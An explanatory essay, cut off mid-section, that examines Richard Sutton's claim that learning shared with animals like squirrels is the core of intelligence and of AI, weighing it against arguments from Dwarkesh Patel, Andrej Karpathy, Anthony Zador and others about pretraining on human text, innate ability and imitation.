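# Sutton's squirrel argument: animal learning, not language, as the core of AI

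## What Sutton claims about squirrels, and why

Richard Sutton's squirrel argument is that the learning humans share with other animals makes up most of intelligence, so work on artificial intelligence (AI) should start from that learning and not from language. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He helped found reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn by trial and error to gain more reward.

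Sutton made the squirrel argument in *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview of 26 September 2025. Patel had brought up Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies what distinguishes humans and how they learn from one another. Sutton asked why anyone would want to distinguish humans, saying that what they share with other animals is more interesting. Patel answered that no other animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors, and that people who want to replicate intelligence need to know what lets humans do it. Sutton said he considered the opposite obvious. He thought that if we understood a squirrel, we would "be almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence", and he called the language part "just a small veneer on the surface".

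Taken literally, this remark is about understanding people, not building machines, but Sutton made it during an argument about whether the AI industry has started in the wrong place. A month earlier, in a talk abstract on Amii's page *The OaK Architecture* (2025), he had written that AI had to a large extent "lost its way" as it grew into an industry.

The AI industry's main product is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of mostly human writing. Engineers call this first and largest stage of training pretraining. It is a form of supervised learning, in which the learner gets the correct output for each input. In pretraining, the input is the text so far and the correct output is whatever the writer put next. Because people wrote most of the text, pretraining is also a kind of imitation learning, which means learning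 to do what a demonstrator did. In reinforcement learning (RL), the learner gets rewards instead of correct outputs. It acts, sees what follows, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought more reward.

Sutton uses three more terms in a strict sense. Experience is the stream of an agent's own sensations, actions and rewards. A world model is the agent's knowledge of what will happen if it takes a given action. Continual learning is learning that goes on throughout use, with no separate training phase. LLMs mostly lack it because their developers set the network's numerical weights before release, and the weights don't change while people use the system.

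### Three claims in one remark

Sutton's remark and the case around it run together three claims that could be true or false separately:

- **Minds:** the learning that humans share with other animals is most of human intelligence.
- **Language:** what language adds on top is small.
- **Engineering:** AI should start from an agent's own experience, and not from human text.

Sutton's phrase "almost all the way there" is about how much remains to explain, not how much humans can do with the remainder. A small addition to a squirrel's machinery might account for nearly everything Patel had in mind, including rockets, once many people share it over many generations. Patel described Henrich's account of seal hunting in the Arctic, where a young hunter has to copy his elders because nobody could reason out every step alone. Sutton said he thought about it the same way, but still called copying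 a small thing on top of trial-and-error and prediction learning. So they disagree less about seal hunting than one might expect. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thought the two had talked past each other because Patel's model of intelligence was science, mathematics and engineering, while Sutton's was the human infant.

The engineering claim does not follow from the other two. Even if squirrel-like learning is 95 percent of human intelligence, a builder might do best to start with text, if text is easy to get and already holds much of what people have learned from experience, and add trial and error afterwards. And even if language is most of human intelligence, learning from experience could still work better in the long run, because a machine that generates its own data does not run out of it. The engineering claim needs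 the further premise that, given enough computing power, a system that starts from human knowledge will end up worse than one that starts from its own experience.

Sutton does hold that premise. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) does not prioritize methods that rely on human input, because they "typically do not scale with computational resources". In July 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he had founded a company, Oak Lab. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called animal learning a source of inspiration but not a constraint.

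### His reasons

Sutton starts from the AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He gave the same definition in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), where he also traced his work on RL to animal learning theory and to his amazement that AI once had no place for reward and penalty. By this definition, a system without a goal is not intelligent, however well it behaves. He does not count text prediction as a goal, because predicting a word does not change the world. He makes the idea of a goal precise using reward, a number the agent receives at every moment and whose total it tries to maximize. For a squirrel, he said, the reward may have to do with getting nuts, and he would add a component for coming to understand one's surroundings.

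This argument is stronger against pretraining than against finished products, because developers also run RL on pretrained models, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to math problems. When Patel raised this, Sutton agreed that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof. He then raised a different objection, that mathematics means working out the consequences of given assumptions, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world.

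A goal also gives the agent what Sutton calls ground truth, something it can be right or wrong about. An agent with a reward can find out whether it acted well, and an agent that predicts what will happen can check its prediction against what does happen. He argues that LLMs learn what a person would say in a situation but never find out what happens as a result of saying it. Patel objected that training does compare each token (a unit of text) that an LLM predicts with the actual next token. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, the thing it should say. A prediction about the world would be about what somebody says in reply, and an unexpected reply would have to change the model.

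He went on to argue that text therefore cannot give a machine a prior, meaning knowledge that a learner has before its own experience starts. He reasoned that a prior is a first guess at the truth, so there can be no prior without a definition of truth. This conclusion seems hasty, because if engineers add a reward later, the reward defines what the earlier guess was about. Sutton also said that people can give an RL agent prior knowledge because there is a way to check it. Patel's case for starting from LLMs depends on being able to add a reward later.

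Nobody gives an animal examples of which muscles to move, so Sutton concludes that supervised learning "is not something that happens in nature". School is a late exception, found only in humans, and "Squirrels don't go to school." In the Sequoia interview, he added that a teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody tells the child how to move its tongue to pronounce the word. His co-founder Khurram Javed said that if he copied Sutton's mouth movements exactly, a very different sound would come out. A demonstration can therefore show the learner what result to aim for, but the learner still has to discover the action that produces it.

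Sutton's argument is a good one about bodies, but it transfers less well to a machine whose only actions are words. Such a machine produces the same kind of output as its demonstrator, so a written sentence is a usable example of what to do. Experiments would have to show how far real animals and infants fit Sutton's description, and he cited none in either interview.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton bases the premise about engineering on the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that over 70 years of research, general methods that use increasingly cheap computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Some 20 years later, search and self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical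 methods won a competition in the 1970s against systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. According to Sutton, built-in knowledge helped at first in each case and pleased the researchers, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from methods that relied on computation instead.

Sutton's favourite example is a pair of DeepMind programs. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. AlphaZero started with only the rules, learned only from its own games, and became the stronger player. Sutton told Patel that the improvement came from dropping human knowledge. In July 2026 he told reporters that the years since had disappointed him, because the industry turned to human data after these programs had shown what a program could learn from its own simulated experience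 (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*).

AlphaZero is strong evidence for a narrower point than the one Sutton needs. A game has known rules and a clear winner, and a program can easily play unlimited practice games. In the Sequoia interview, Sutton conceded that AlphaGo was possible because "we know how the moves work", and said the field still lacks an agent that learns a model of an unfamiliar world and then plans with it.

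Sutton thinks LLMs partly follow the bitter lesson and partly go against it, since they scale enormously with computation but also absorb human knowledge, and the internet holds a finite amount of it. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. But he hedges this inference more than his reputation suggests. In the 2019 essay he had already granted that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other". He told Patel that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, though nothing in principle makes it bad. He suggested this happens because people get locked into their approach, but said he was speculating. Later in that conversation he described the bitter lesson as an empirical observation about one period of 70 years, which need not apply to the next 70. The engineering claim is therefore an induction from a handful of cases.

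### The agent he would build

In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, Sutton (2022) described a machine that starts from experience as an agent with four parts. A squirrel on a branch near a bird feeder can serve as an example.

Perception turns the stream of sights, sounds and past actions into a state, a summary of where the squirrel is now. The policy maps that state to an action, such as jumping. The value function maps the state to a number, the total reward the squirrel can expect from there on. The transition model predicts the next state for any action the squirrel might take, so the squirrel can consider a jump before making it, which Sutton calls planning. All four parts learn all the time. The transition model is also Sutton's answer to the worry that reward carries too little information to teach an animal very much, because the squirrel learns the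 model from everything it senses, and reward is only a small (if crucial) part of that. He wants the model to cover more than physics. In a talk in July 2026 he gave the example of asking whether one would be happy after accepting a certain job, according to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*.

Sutton limited the four parts of the model to what many disciplines agree on and what holds for any decision maker in any world. This rule leaves out language and everything else that sets people apart from other animals. It also leaves out the special knowledge that evolution builds into each species, and a squirrel presumably has a lot of it. The rule is reasonable for finding common ground between psychology and engineering. But because Sutton excluded language from the start, its absence from the model is not evidence that language matters little.

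The value function learns by temporal-difference learning, a method Sutton helped invent. It solves the problem of learning from delayed rewards. In chess, for example, the reward comes only at the end of the game, but a player has to learn from moves made long before. With Sutton's method, the player learns from changes in its own forecast during the game. When capturing a piece raises its expected chance of winning, that increase reinforces the move that led to it.

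For the squirrel, take three stages: branch, pole, feeder. Reaching the feeder brings a reward of 1 and ends the trial, and nothing else brings any reward. After each step the squirrel updates the value V of the state s that it has just left:

V(s) becomes V(s) + a[r + gV(s') − V(s)]

Here r is the reward on that step and s' is the state the squirrel has reached. The learning rate a, set to 0.5, controls how far the estimate moves. The discount g, set to 0.9, makes later reward count for a little less. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between what the squirrel expected and what it expects one step later. All values start at 0.

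On the first trial, the jump from branch to pole doesn't change the branch's value, because the pole's value is still 0. The step from pole to feeder gives a reward of 1, so the pole's value rises to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. On the second trial, the branch's value rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225, and the pole's value then rises to 0.75. On the third, the branch's value rises to 0.225 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225) = 0.45.

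| After trial | Value of the pole | Value of the branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 |

With more trials, the pole's value approaches 1 and the branch's approaches 0.9. The branch never provides a reward itself, but credit for reaching the feeder passes back through the pole to the branch, so no teacher has to tell the squirrel that the branch was a good place to jump from. Since 1997, some neuroscientists have interpreted brief bursts of the brain chemical dopamine as this same error signal, which is one reason Sutton thinks he is describing animals as well as programs.

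The example is easy partly because the squirrel's situation is already divided into three clear states. A real squirrel has to work out from its eyes and feet that it is on the pole. Sutton and his co-authors wrote in the Alberta Plan that perception is perhaps the least well understood of the four parts.

### Older versions of the idea

Sutton told Patel that he sees himself as a classicist more than a contrarian, and his views do have precedents. Turing (1950) proposed to build a machine like a child's mind, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and to educate it partly by reward and punishment. But Turing thought these could be only part of the teaching, because their number limits how much information they can convey, and he expected that a language for giving orders would greatly reduce the number needed. Sutton invokes Turing for the idea of a machine that learns from experience,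 but Turing at most partly supports him on language. Sutton's description of language as a veneer goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who applied the term to reasoning. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) described deliberate reasoning as the thinnest veneer of human thought, which works only because much older knowledge of sensing and moving supports it. (Moravec's paradox, which Sutton mentioned to Patel, is the related observation that chess is easy for computers and walking is hard.) Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, attacked the assumption that intelligence consists in manipulating symbols. He belonged to a movement that modeled its robots on insects and other small animals, as How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* recounts, though these robots depended more on reacting than on learning.

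### From a veneer to a quarter

In the Sequoia interview, Sutton estimated that fluent language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He called LLMs an amazing scientific breakthrough in the skilful use of language, but complained that people take them for all of AI.

Crediting LLMs with a quarter of AI is hard to reconcile with calling language a small veneer, because someone who understood only the other three quarters of human intelligence would not be almost all the way to understanding it. The conflict eases a little because Sutton was comparing people with squirrels in 2025 and judging how much of AI LLMs had achieved in 2026, and neither phrase reports a measurement. But in 2026 he also said that language and learning from others are extremely important, and that language, society and culture give humans big advantages, though he still held that humans differ from other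 animals only in degree. His claim about language has probably weakened from "adds little" to "adds less than the industry thinks", and his claim about minds from "almost all" to "most". The engineering claim can stay as it was, because it never depended on how much language adds.

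## The case for starting from human language

Patel's main argument against Sutton is about the engineering claim. It starts from a practical problem with trial and error, which is that a learner that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

Suppose an untrained network writes proofs by picking each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Its chance of producing a particular 100-token proof is 1 in 50,000^100, a number with 470 digits. Many other proofs might also be correct, but far too few to give the network a realistic chance of finding one. Suppose instead that a model pretrained on human text solves the same problem once in a hundred attempts. An engineer can run it a thousand times and reward the ten or so successes, which makes whatever led to them more likely. In the September 2025 interview, Patel called this starting point a good prior because it lets a model get some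 answers right, which RL can then improve on.

A better prior also increases how much a model can learn from each attempt. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, his follow-up about a week later, Patel (2025) estimated that an LLM rewarded only for the final outcome learns about one bit of information per episode, a full attempt that can run to tens of thousands of tokens. A pass-or-fail reward can carry at most one bit, and it reaches that maximum only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1 percent the average is 0.08 bits, and for the untrained network it is practically zero.

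Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, ran into this problem in OpenAI's early years, when he was working there on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 interview, that the agent stumbled around hitting keys and got rewards too rarely to learn. Researchers now build such agents on top of language models, and he thinks the language models had to come first. This is one person's recollection, and computers and networks also improved in the meantime, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. But the agent's failure is what one would expect if the argument from the prior is right.

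### Fossil fuel

Sutton objects that human text will run out. In his follow-up, Patel answered with AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuel. Fossil fuels are finite too, but Patel thinks civilization could not have got from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without them. He made the same point about AlphaGo, which was superhuman even though it started from human games. He thinks human data stops helping much at a large enough scale but does no harm. He also noted that AlphaZero used far more computing power than AlphaGo, so comparing them is a less clean test of the value of human knowledge than Sutton suggests.

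The comparison only works if something replaces the fuel. In the Sequoia Capital interview, the host Sonya Huang suggested synthetic data, which is training data generated by a program. Sutton called it "just a big mistake", because a simulated world is always far smaller than the real one. His co-founder Khurram Javed asked who would produce the data if the engineers at the big labs all went on vacation. Huang pointed to self-driving companies that had trained their cars mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep repairing the simulator whenever real roads differed from it, and that an agent should build and correct its own simulator. His point about labour is fair, but he did not dispute that cars trained this way can drive.

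RL on top of pretraining is another candidate, since the model's own attempts supply new data. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that his company was seeing the same scaling in RL as in pretraining, on math contests and many other kinds of task. He said performance rises with the logarithm of training time, so each equal gain takes several times more training. People also still choose the tasks. When Patel restated Sutton's case in the follow-up, he called these training environments "human furnished playgrounds". So Amodei's report weakens the worry about running out of text more than the worry about depending on people.

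By 2026, Sutton had softened his earlier objections to the prior itself, which were that it lacks a ground truth and that researchers get locked into human knowledge. He told the Sequoia hosts that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", but that in practice people attached to existing knowledge had wanted to minimize learning. Javed went further and said developers could do as much pretraining as they wanted. His objection was that the model stops learning afterwards.

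Javed also gave more substantial reasons for the lock-in worry than Sutton's guess about psychology. He does not think anyone can take an existing LLM and start updating it with his and Sutton's methods, because under those methods a network learns how to learn while it acquires its knowledge, so training would have to start over. He added that results would get worse before they got better, and that the big labs are too committed to a product to accept that. Both reasons count against building on today's LLMs but not against using human text, since a new network could also learn from it.

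Patel's argument therefore still holds, but it supports LLMs less strongly than their defenders might want. He conceded that a method that starts with no human knowledge will probably one day outperform all earlier methods. He expects LLMs to reach artificial general intelligence first and then build successors that follow Sutton's vision. If so, he and Sutton largely agree on what AI will eventually become, but disagree about how it will get there.

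### Is imitation a short kind of reinforcement learning?

Patel also disputed the distinction Sutton relies on between imitation learning and RL. He said imitation learning is just RL with a very short horizon: "The episode is a token long." In his account, the model guesses the next token and gets a reward based on how good the guess was.

The mathematics partly supports him. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Suppose the model draws a guess from its own probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if the guess matches and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected reward is p, so RL changes the weights in whatever direction raises p. Pretraining changes them in the direction that raises log p. For any single token these directions are the same, because whatever raises p also raises log p. The size of the push differs:

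change in p = p × change in log p

If the model gives the right token a probability p of 0.001, the average update from RL is a thousandth as large as the update from pretraining. The RL learner is rewarded only when it happens to pick the right token, whereas in pretraining it is shown the right token every time.

But a one-token episode leaves out how an action affects what happens next, which is what Sutton cares about. When a squirrel jumps from a branch, where it lands depends on how it jumped. In pretraining, the text is fixed, so the model's output never changes what comes next. If the model favours "pole" where the text has "feeder", its next prediction still continues from "feeder". In the temporal-difference formula, the episode ends after each token, so the value of the next state is always 0 and the error simplifies to r − V(s). The learner has no later reward to trace back to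 an earlier choice. This is why Sutton told Patel that text prediction is not a goal.

Patel anticipated this objection. In the follow-up, he agreed that the text only records what a human was likely to say, and asked instead whether imitation helps a model learn from ground truth later. He compared Sutton to someone telling a dairy worker to stop heating the milk because people will want to drink it cold. The concession only slightly weakens his case, because the argument from the prior works even if imitation and RL are as different as heating and cooling.

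### The zebra and "crappy evolution"

Sutton can still point to animals, which seem to manage without anything like pretraining. Karpathy (2025) denied this in *Animals vs Ghosts*. He considered AlphaZero and animals such as squirrels, which people offer as proof that a machine could learn everything from experience. He set AlphaZero aside because Go is a simple, closed environment, essentially a harder version of tic-tac-toe.

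Karpathy's counterexample was a newborn zebra, which runs around the savannah and follows its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. An RL agent that started blank would begin by moving its muscles at random, and a foal that did so could not run that soon. He concluded that evolution must have encoded a powerful starting point in the animal's DNA. Much of what people call animal learning is, he thinks, maturation of the brain, and the rest adjusts what is already there. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution" because engineers can't rerun evolution but can give a model a starting point by training it on data from the internet.

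Patel challenged this comparison when he interviewed Karpathy two weeks later. He said human DNA holds three gigabytes (the usual figure is under one, which strengthens his point), far too little to specify every connection in a brain. He argued that people must therefore inherit a way of learning more than they inherit knowledge, whereas pretraining fills a network with facts. Karpathy agreed that Patel was right to push back. He said that during pretraining a network learns facts and, separately, forms internal procedures for solving problems and adapting to its prompt. He would like to remove much of the factual knowledge and keep the procedures, which he calls the cognitive core, because he suspects that models rely too heavily on memorized facts. This brings him closer to Sutton than his essay does, since he too thinks human knowledge may be limiting the models, although he still wants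 to use human text to produce the core.

Sutton's closest reply is a general complaint, in the Sequoia Capital interview, that people had somehow come to see nature and nurture as opposed. He said a mind starts with prior knowledge, gains more, and then treats the result as its new prior. A foal born with skills easily fits that account.

The zebra foal is good evidence that animals do not start blank, so their success does not prove that a blank learner would succeed. It is much weaker evidence that text can stand in for evolution. A zebra's inborn skills come from ancestors that acted in the world and survived or died as a result, so evolution had something like Sutton's ground truth. Writers also learn from consequences, but the model receives only their accounts of those consequences, mixed with a great deal that nobody tested.

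The zebra example also bears on Sutton's claim about minds. If Karpathy is right, humans may share most of their intelligence with squirrels, but largely through inheritance, with learning contributing less than Sutton supposes. Karpathy even told Patel that people hardly use RL for problem-solving, only for motor tasks like throwing a ball through a hoop. He offered this as a personal view and cited no experiments.

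Karpathy conceded a good deal to Sutton on other points. He agreed that animals don't do supervised learning, because an animal may watch a demonstration but nobody moves its body for it. The closest case he could think of was an adult holding a child's hand around a spoon, and he doubted that even this counts. He suggested that a better machine version of how people learn from examples would be a form of RL in which the model is shown a math problem and a worked solution, asked to solve the problem, and given a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

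He also agreed that LLMs are not pure products of the bitter lesson, because people write the pretraining text, select the examples for later training and tune the mix of RL tasks. He called LLMs "practically" in line with the bitter lesson, at least compared with much of what came before. He regards the pure version as an ideal to pursue, even if it is never reached.

Karpathy calls what the labs are building "ghosts", imperfect replicas of people distilled from their documents. Developers might gradually train these ghosts to be more like animals, or the two might drift further apart and end up related as planes are to birds. The comparison with planes counters the claim that AI must resemble a squirrel because squirrels are intelligent, but it gives less support to starting from text. Planes and birds obey the same aerodynamics, and Sutton would say that his four-part agent describes the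 corresponding principles of intelligence.

### Squirrels and theorems

Most people who pay for AI want abilities that a squirrel doesn't have. Karpathy told Patel that he had always distrusted games as a path to general AI because he wanted something like an accountant. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Huang told Sutton that squirrels are wonderful at jumping off trees but can't prove theorems, and that a person who wants to learn to prove theorems goes to school. Her co-host Alfred Lin added that engineers have to think a rocket through before they launch it, without yet knowing whether it will work. He also said that school had given him 10,000 years of accumulated knowledge much faster than experience could have.

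Sutton replied that squirrels don't have DVDs or iPods either, and that they don't play chess. He appealed to Moravec's paradox, that chess is easy for computers while walking is hard. To support his view that people and squirrels differ only in degree, he said that a squirrel will always get into your bird feeder, whatever obstacles you put in its way. He counts that as a kind of abstract thinking. He agreed with Lin's point about rockets, that an agent must be able to plan and imagine.

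Moravec's paradox is a good reason to doubt that a theorem prover is a nearly complete mind. But it weakens Sutton's case against someone who wants theorems. If proofs are easier for computers than climbing trees, that person doesn't need to build a machine that climbs trees first. LLMs with RL reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Patel had already pointed out, without anyone first having to build an AI with a squirrel's abilities.

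The claim about degree is harder to judge because Sutton did not say what he was measuring. Javed asked whether people 1,000 years ago were as intelligent as people now, and everyone agreed that the brain has hardly changed. This shows how much culture can add without changing the brain, but it only compares humans with other humans. A squirrel would not learn algebra in a classroom, so something in the human brain makes the lessons usable. That addition may well be small, as Sutton believes, but Huang and Lin were asking about it.

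Javed answered that an agent could learn human culture as part of its experience. He thinks current systems lack a different skill, Einstein's ability to form new abstractions and plan with them, and that researchers can study this skill in simple movement as well as in advanced science. That would make squirrels convenient to study. He and Sutton have yet to show that the same methods carry over from movement to physics.

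Sutton has a better reply to Karpathy's wish for an accountant. Patel observed that new employees become useful by learning how a company works and what its clients prefer. Sutton replied that the world is too big for anyone to build in all of this knowledge beforehand. An accountant has to learn about particular clients on the job, and knowing the average client isn't enough. Patel agreed that an agent needs this ability whatever its builders start from. So the wish for useful machines is a reason to start from language, but it is also a reason to want the ability to learn on the job, which squirrels have and LLMs mostly lack.

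### Has Sutton defined the answer into his terms?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, thinks much of the dispute comes from Sutton's vocabulary. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, he granted that building agents that learn continually from the real world might be a better approach. But he found that Sutton used words in ways that didn't match their definitions or common usage, which led to claims he called absurd, such as that LLMs have no goals and are not intelligent. He described this as a form of essentialism, in which a critic says LLMs can never do X because they lack Y, then ignores anyone who shows that they can do X and often have Y too.

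The charge about goals is only half right, because Sutton had conceded that RL can give an LLM a goal. His definition excludes LLMs that have only been pretrained, but not those given a goal through RL. A reader of Mowshowitz's post made the sharper point that the goals in McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which Sutton uses, need not be the agent's own, since one can imagine an intelligent servant.

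The charge better fits what Sutton said about generalization, meaning how training on one thing affects what a system does on others. Patel cited the range of Olympiad problems that LLMs can solve. Sutton answered that if a problem has only one solution, finding it is not generalization. Patel then brought up programming, where many designs meet the same specification and models were getting better at choosing ones that developers like. Sutton said that nothing in the training algorithm would cause this, and that people had probably fiddled with the system until it generalized well. By this standard, it is hard to see what an LLM could do that would count as generalization. Mowshowitz answered Sutton's complaint that these systems generalize poorly to unfamiliar situations with "So do humans", which is also a weak argument.

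Scott Alexander, another blogger, disputes the idea that an LLM merely predicts text. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, he draws on predictive coding, a theory on which the brain organizes itself by constantly predicting its next sensation and correcting its connections when it is wrong. Yet a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about their next sensation. Alexander argues that the task that shaped an LLM is similarly different from what goes on inside it, and that people confuse the two. He cites a study of how the model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, in which Anthropic researchers found that it tracks its position along the line with helical structures in a six-dimensional space. This is very different from looking up which token usually follows another.

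Sutton could accept most of this, because his own agent also learns its model of the world by predicting what it will sense. He objects that an animal also predicts what will follow from its own actions. Patel conceded that developers do not specifically train LLMs to model the effects of their actions, but he complained that denying them a "world model" for that reason defines the term by how one thinks a system must acquire such a model. Sutton's basic definition avoids this complaint, because anyone can test whether a system predicts the consequences of an action. But when Patel pointed out that an LLM will answer if you ask what a user is likely to say next, Sutton refused to count the answer as a real prediction, because an unexpected reply would not change the model. This adds a requirement that the system learn, which a system could fail even if it knew what its actions would cause.

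## What animals and children show

### How much of its skill does a squirrel learn?

"Squirrels can learn all about the world," Sutton told Patel, and took this as evidence that learning does not need a teacher. But a squirrel might know a lot about the world without having learned it. Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from the genome.

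Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, agrees with Sutton that children don't rely mainly on supervised learning. One network that answers questions about images needed more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who asked one question every second, day and night, would take nearly four months to collect that many answers. But Zador doubts that a cleverer learning method explains the difference, because many animals have so little time to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch. He also lists squirrels, which jump from tree to tree within months of birth, though that leaves plenty of time for practice.

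His best example is the deer mouse. Closely related species dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. When foster mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still dig like their biological parents, so they can't have learned the design from the mice that raised them. Sutton could reply that a mouse inherits a preference for a certain kind of burrow, which acts as its reward, and learns the digging by trial and error. That may be true, but the inherited preference would still explain why the species differ.

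Zador thinks evolution favours instinct in some cases and learning in others. If one species performs at 98 percent of its adult level at birth and another starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up, the first will outcompete the second, other things being equal. Learning is an advantage when the world changes faster than genes can. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit is.

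Patel's objection to Karpathy, that DNA is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, is what Zador calls the genomic bottleneck, and Zador works out the numbers. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, so it holds at most 6 billion bits. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes 10^14 connections. To name the target of one connection among 10^11 neurons takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits. The full wiring diagram therefore needs about

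10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

This is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if the genome encoded nothing else. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to hold its wiring diagram, which takes about 58,000 bits for 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. The wiring is largely the same from one worm to the next.

A larger animal's genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" could wire up any number of neurons, but the resulting network would not be interesting. Zador thinks real brains repeat a few standard circuits many times. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Koulakov, Shuvaev and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from his group, models the way a genome encodes a brain's wiring as lossy compression, which shrinks a network's description by discarding detail.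 The researchers compressed several standard artificial networks by orders of magnitude, and the networks still performed well before any training.

The genomic bottleneck supports Sutton more than Zador's title suggests. One of Zador's examples of a compact rule is to take the rules of Go and find the network that plays it best, which is an instruction to learn. A small genome can't store many facts about particular trees, so an animal has to learn those from experience. Zador's account of how rats find their way shows how inborn ability and learning might work together. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, brain cells that represent places start forming a map, so the ability to make maps is inborn, but the contents of each map depend on where the rat has been.

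Experiments on squirrels fit this division. In *Acrobatic squirrels learn to leap and land on tree branches without falling*, Hunt, Jinn and colleagues (2021) first tested free-ranging fox squirrels on three artificial branches that looked equally thick but bent by different amounts. A squirrel that walks further out has a shorter gap to cross, but it loses more of its push as the branch bends. The squirrels took off earlier from the bendier branches, sometimes leaping more than three body lengths. In a model that predicted their choices well, flexibility had about six times as much weight as distance.

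The researchers then had five squirrels jump from a steel beam 2.9 times as flexible as any earlier take-off point. At first they missed the ideal landing height by up to half a body length, but they improved over five trials, mostly by changing their take-off speed. None fell, because they could swing under or over the perch when they landed poorly. In a third experiment, the squirrels surprised the researchers by pushing off a vertical wall mid-leap on medium and long jumps, often to slow themselves down.

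Five trials is far too few for an animal that starts from random muscle movements. Hunt and colleagues describe the learning as recalibration of an existing motor policy. Their experiment shows that squirrels keep learning from the results of their actions, as Sutton says, but it can't show where the existing policy came from, because these squirrels had already spent their lives in trees. Some of the skill may lie in the squirrel's body rather than its brain. *Free-ranging squirrels perform stable, above-branch landings by balancing using leg force* reports that the forelimbs handle over 80 percent of the landing energy, and suggests that robots could get similar stability partly from the design of their legs and feet.

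Nut-opening shows more clearly where a skill comes from. *Population differences and learning effects in walnut feeding technique by the Japanese squirrel* (Tamura, 2011) compared animals from two places in Japan. All the squirrels caught where walnuts grow used the best technique for opening them, but only 8 percent of those caught where walnuts are absent did. Tamura then gave walnuts to zoo squirrels that had never had them. After two months, all five six-month-olds had the technique, as did half of those aged one to two, but none older than three did. So squirrels learn this skill, but mostly when young. This fits poorly with Sutton's picture of learning that never stops, although the groups were small and older squirrels may have been less interested in walnuts.

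Zador is nearly as bold as Sutton about how close squirrels are to people. He sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks, and thinks the gap between mouse and human might be smaller than the gap between AI (in 2019) and the mouse. One of his reasons is that mammals had the basic layout of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, about 100 million years ago, while modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago. This timing suggests that the last step to humans was easy for evolution, but it doesn't show how much that step changed what people can do.

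If Zador is right, understanding a squirrel requires knowing both its learning rule and what evolution built in before it started learning. Karpathy raised the same problem with his newborn zebra. Zador describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement algorithm in which the reward is the number of offspring. It works slowly over generations, while learning works quickly within each life. He suggests that training an artificial network corresponds to both processes together, so comparing it only with what an animal learns in its lifetime is misleading.

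The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds a similar view of minds. In *Game over for pure LLMs*, written after the Patel interview, he says that he and Sutton very much agree about the problems of LLMs, including their lack of world models, but agree less about the solutions. Sutton puts more weight on RL. Marcus prefers innate constraints and neurosymbolic methods, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, though he thinks AI will quite likely need some of both. Zador's evidence supports Marcus on the importance of innate structure in animals. But that structure evolved through trial and error on an enormous scale, without a designer, so the evidence doesn't show that engineers should write the constraints by hand, which Sutton warns against in his bitter lesson.

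I lean towards Zador on how animals start out and towards Sutton on how they adjust afterwards. Nobody has measured what share of a squirrel's ability is inborn, and inborn ability and learning work together so closely that a single percentage may not mean much.

### Do animals and children imitate?

Sutton also told Patel that "there's no basic animal learning process called imitation". He said animals do have basic processes for prediction and for trial-and-error control. Whether he is right about imitation depends on what counts as imitation.

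Suppose a young squirrel watches an adult open a hickory nut. If it copies the adult's movements, psychologists call this imitation in the strict sense. If it learns only that the nut can be opened and has food inside, then works out its own way in, they call it emulation. A third possibility is that a teacher corrects each bite by specifying the exact muscle movements the squirrel should have made. Only this third case is supervised learning, and it is the closest of the three to how an LLM learns from text.

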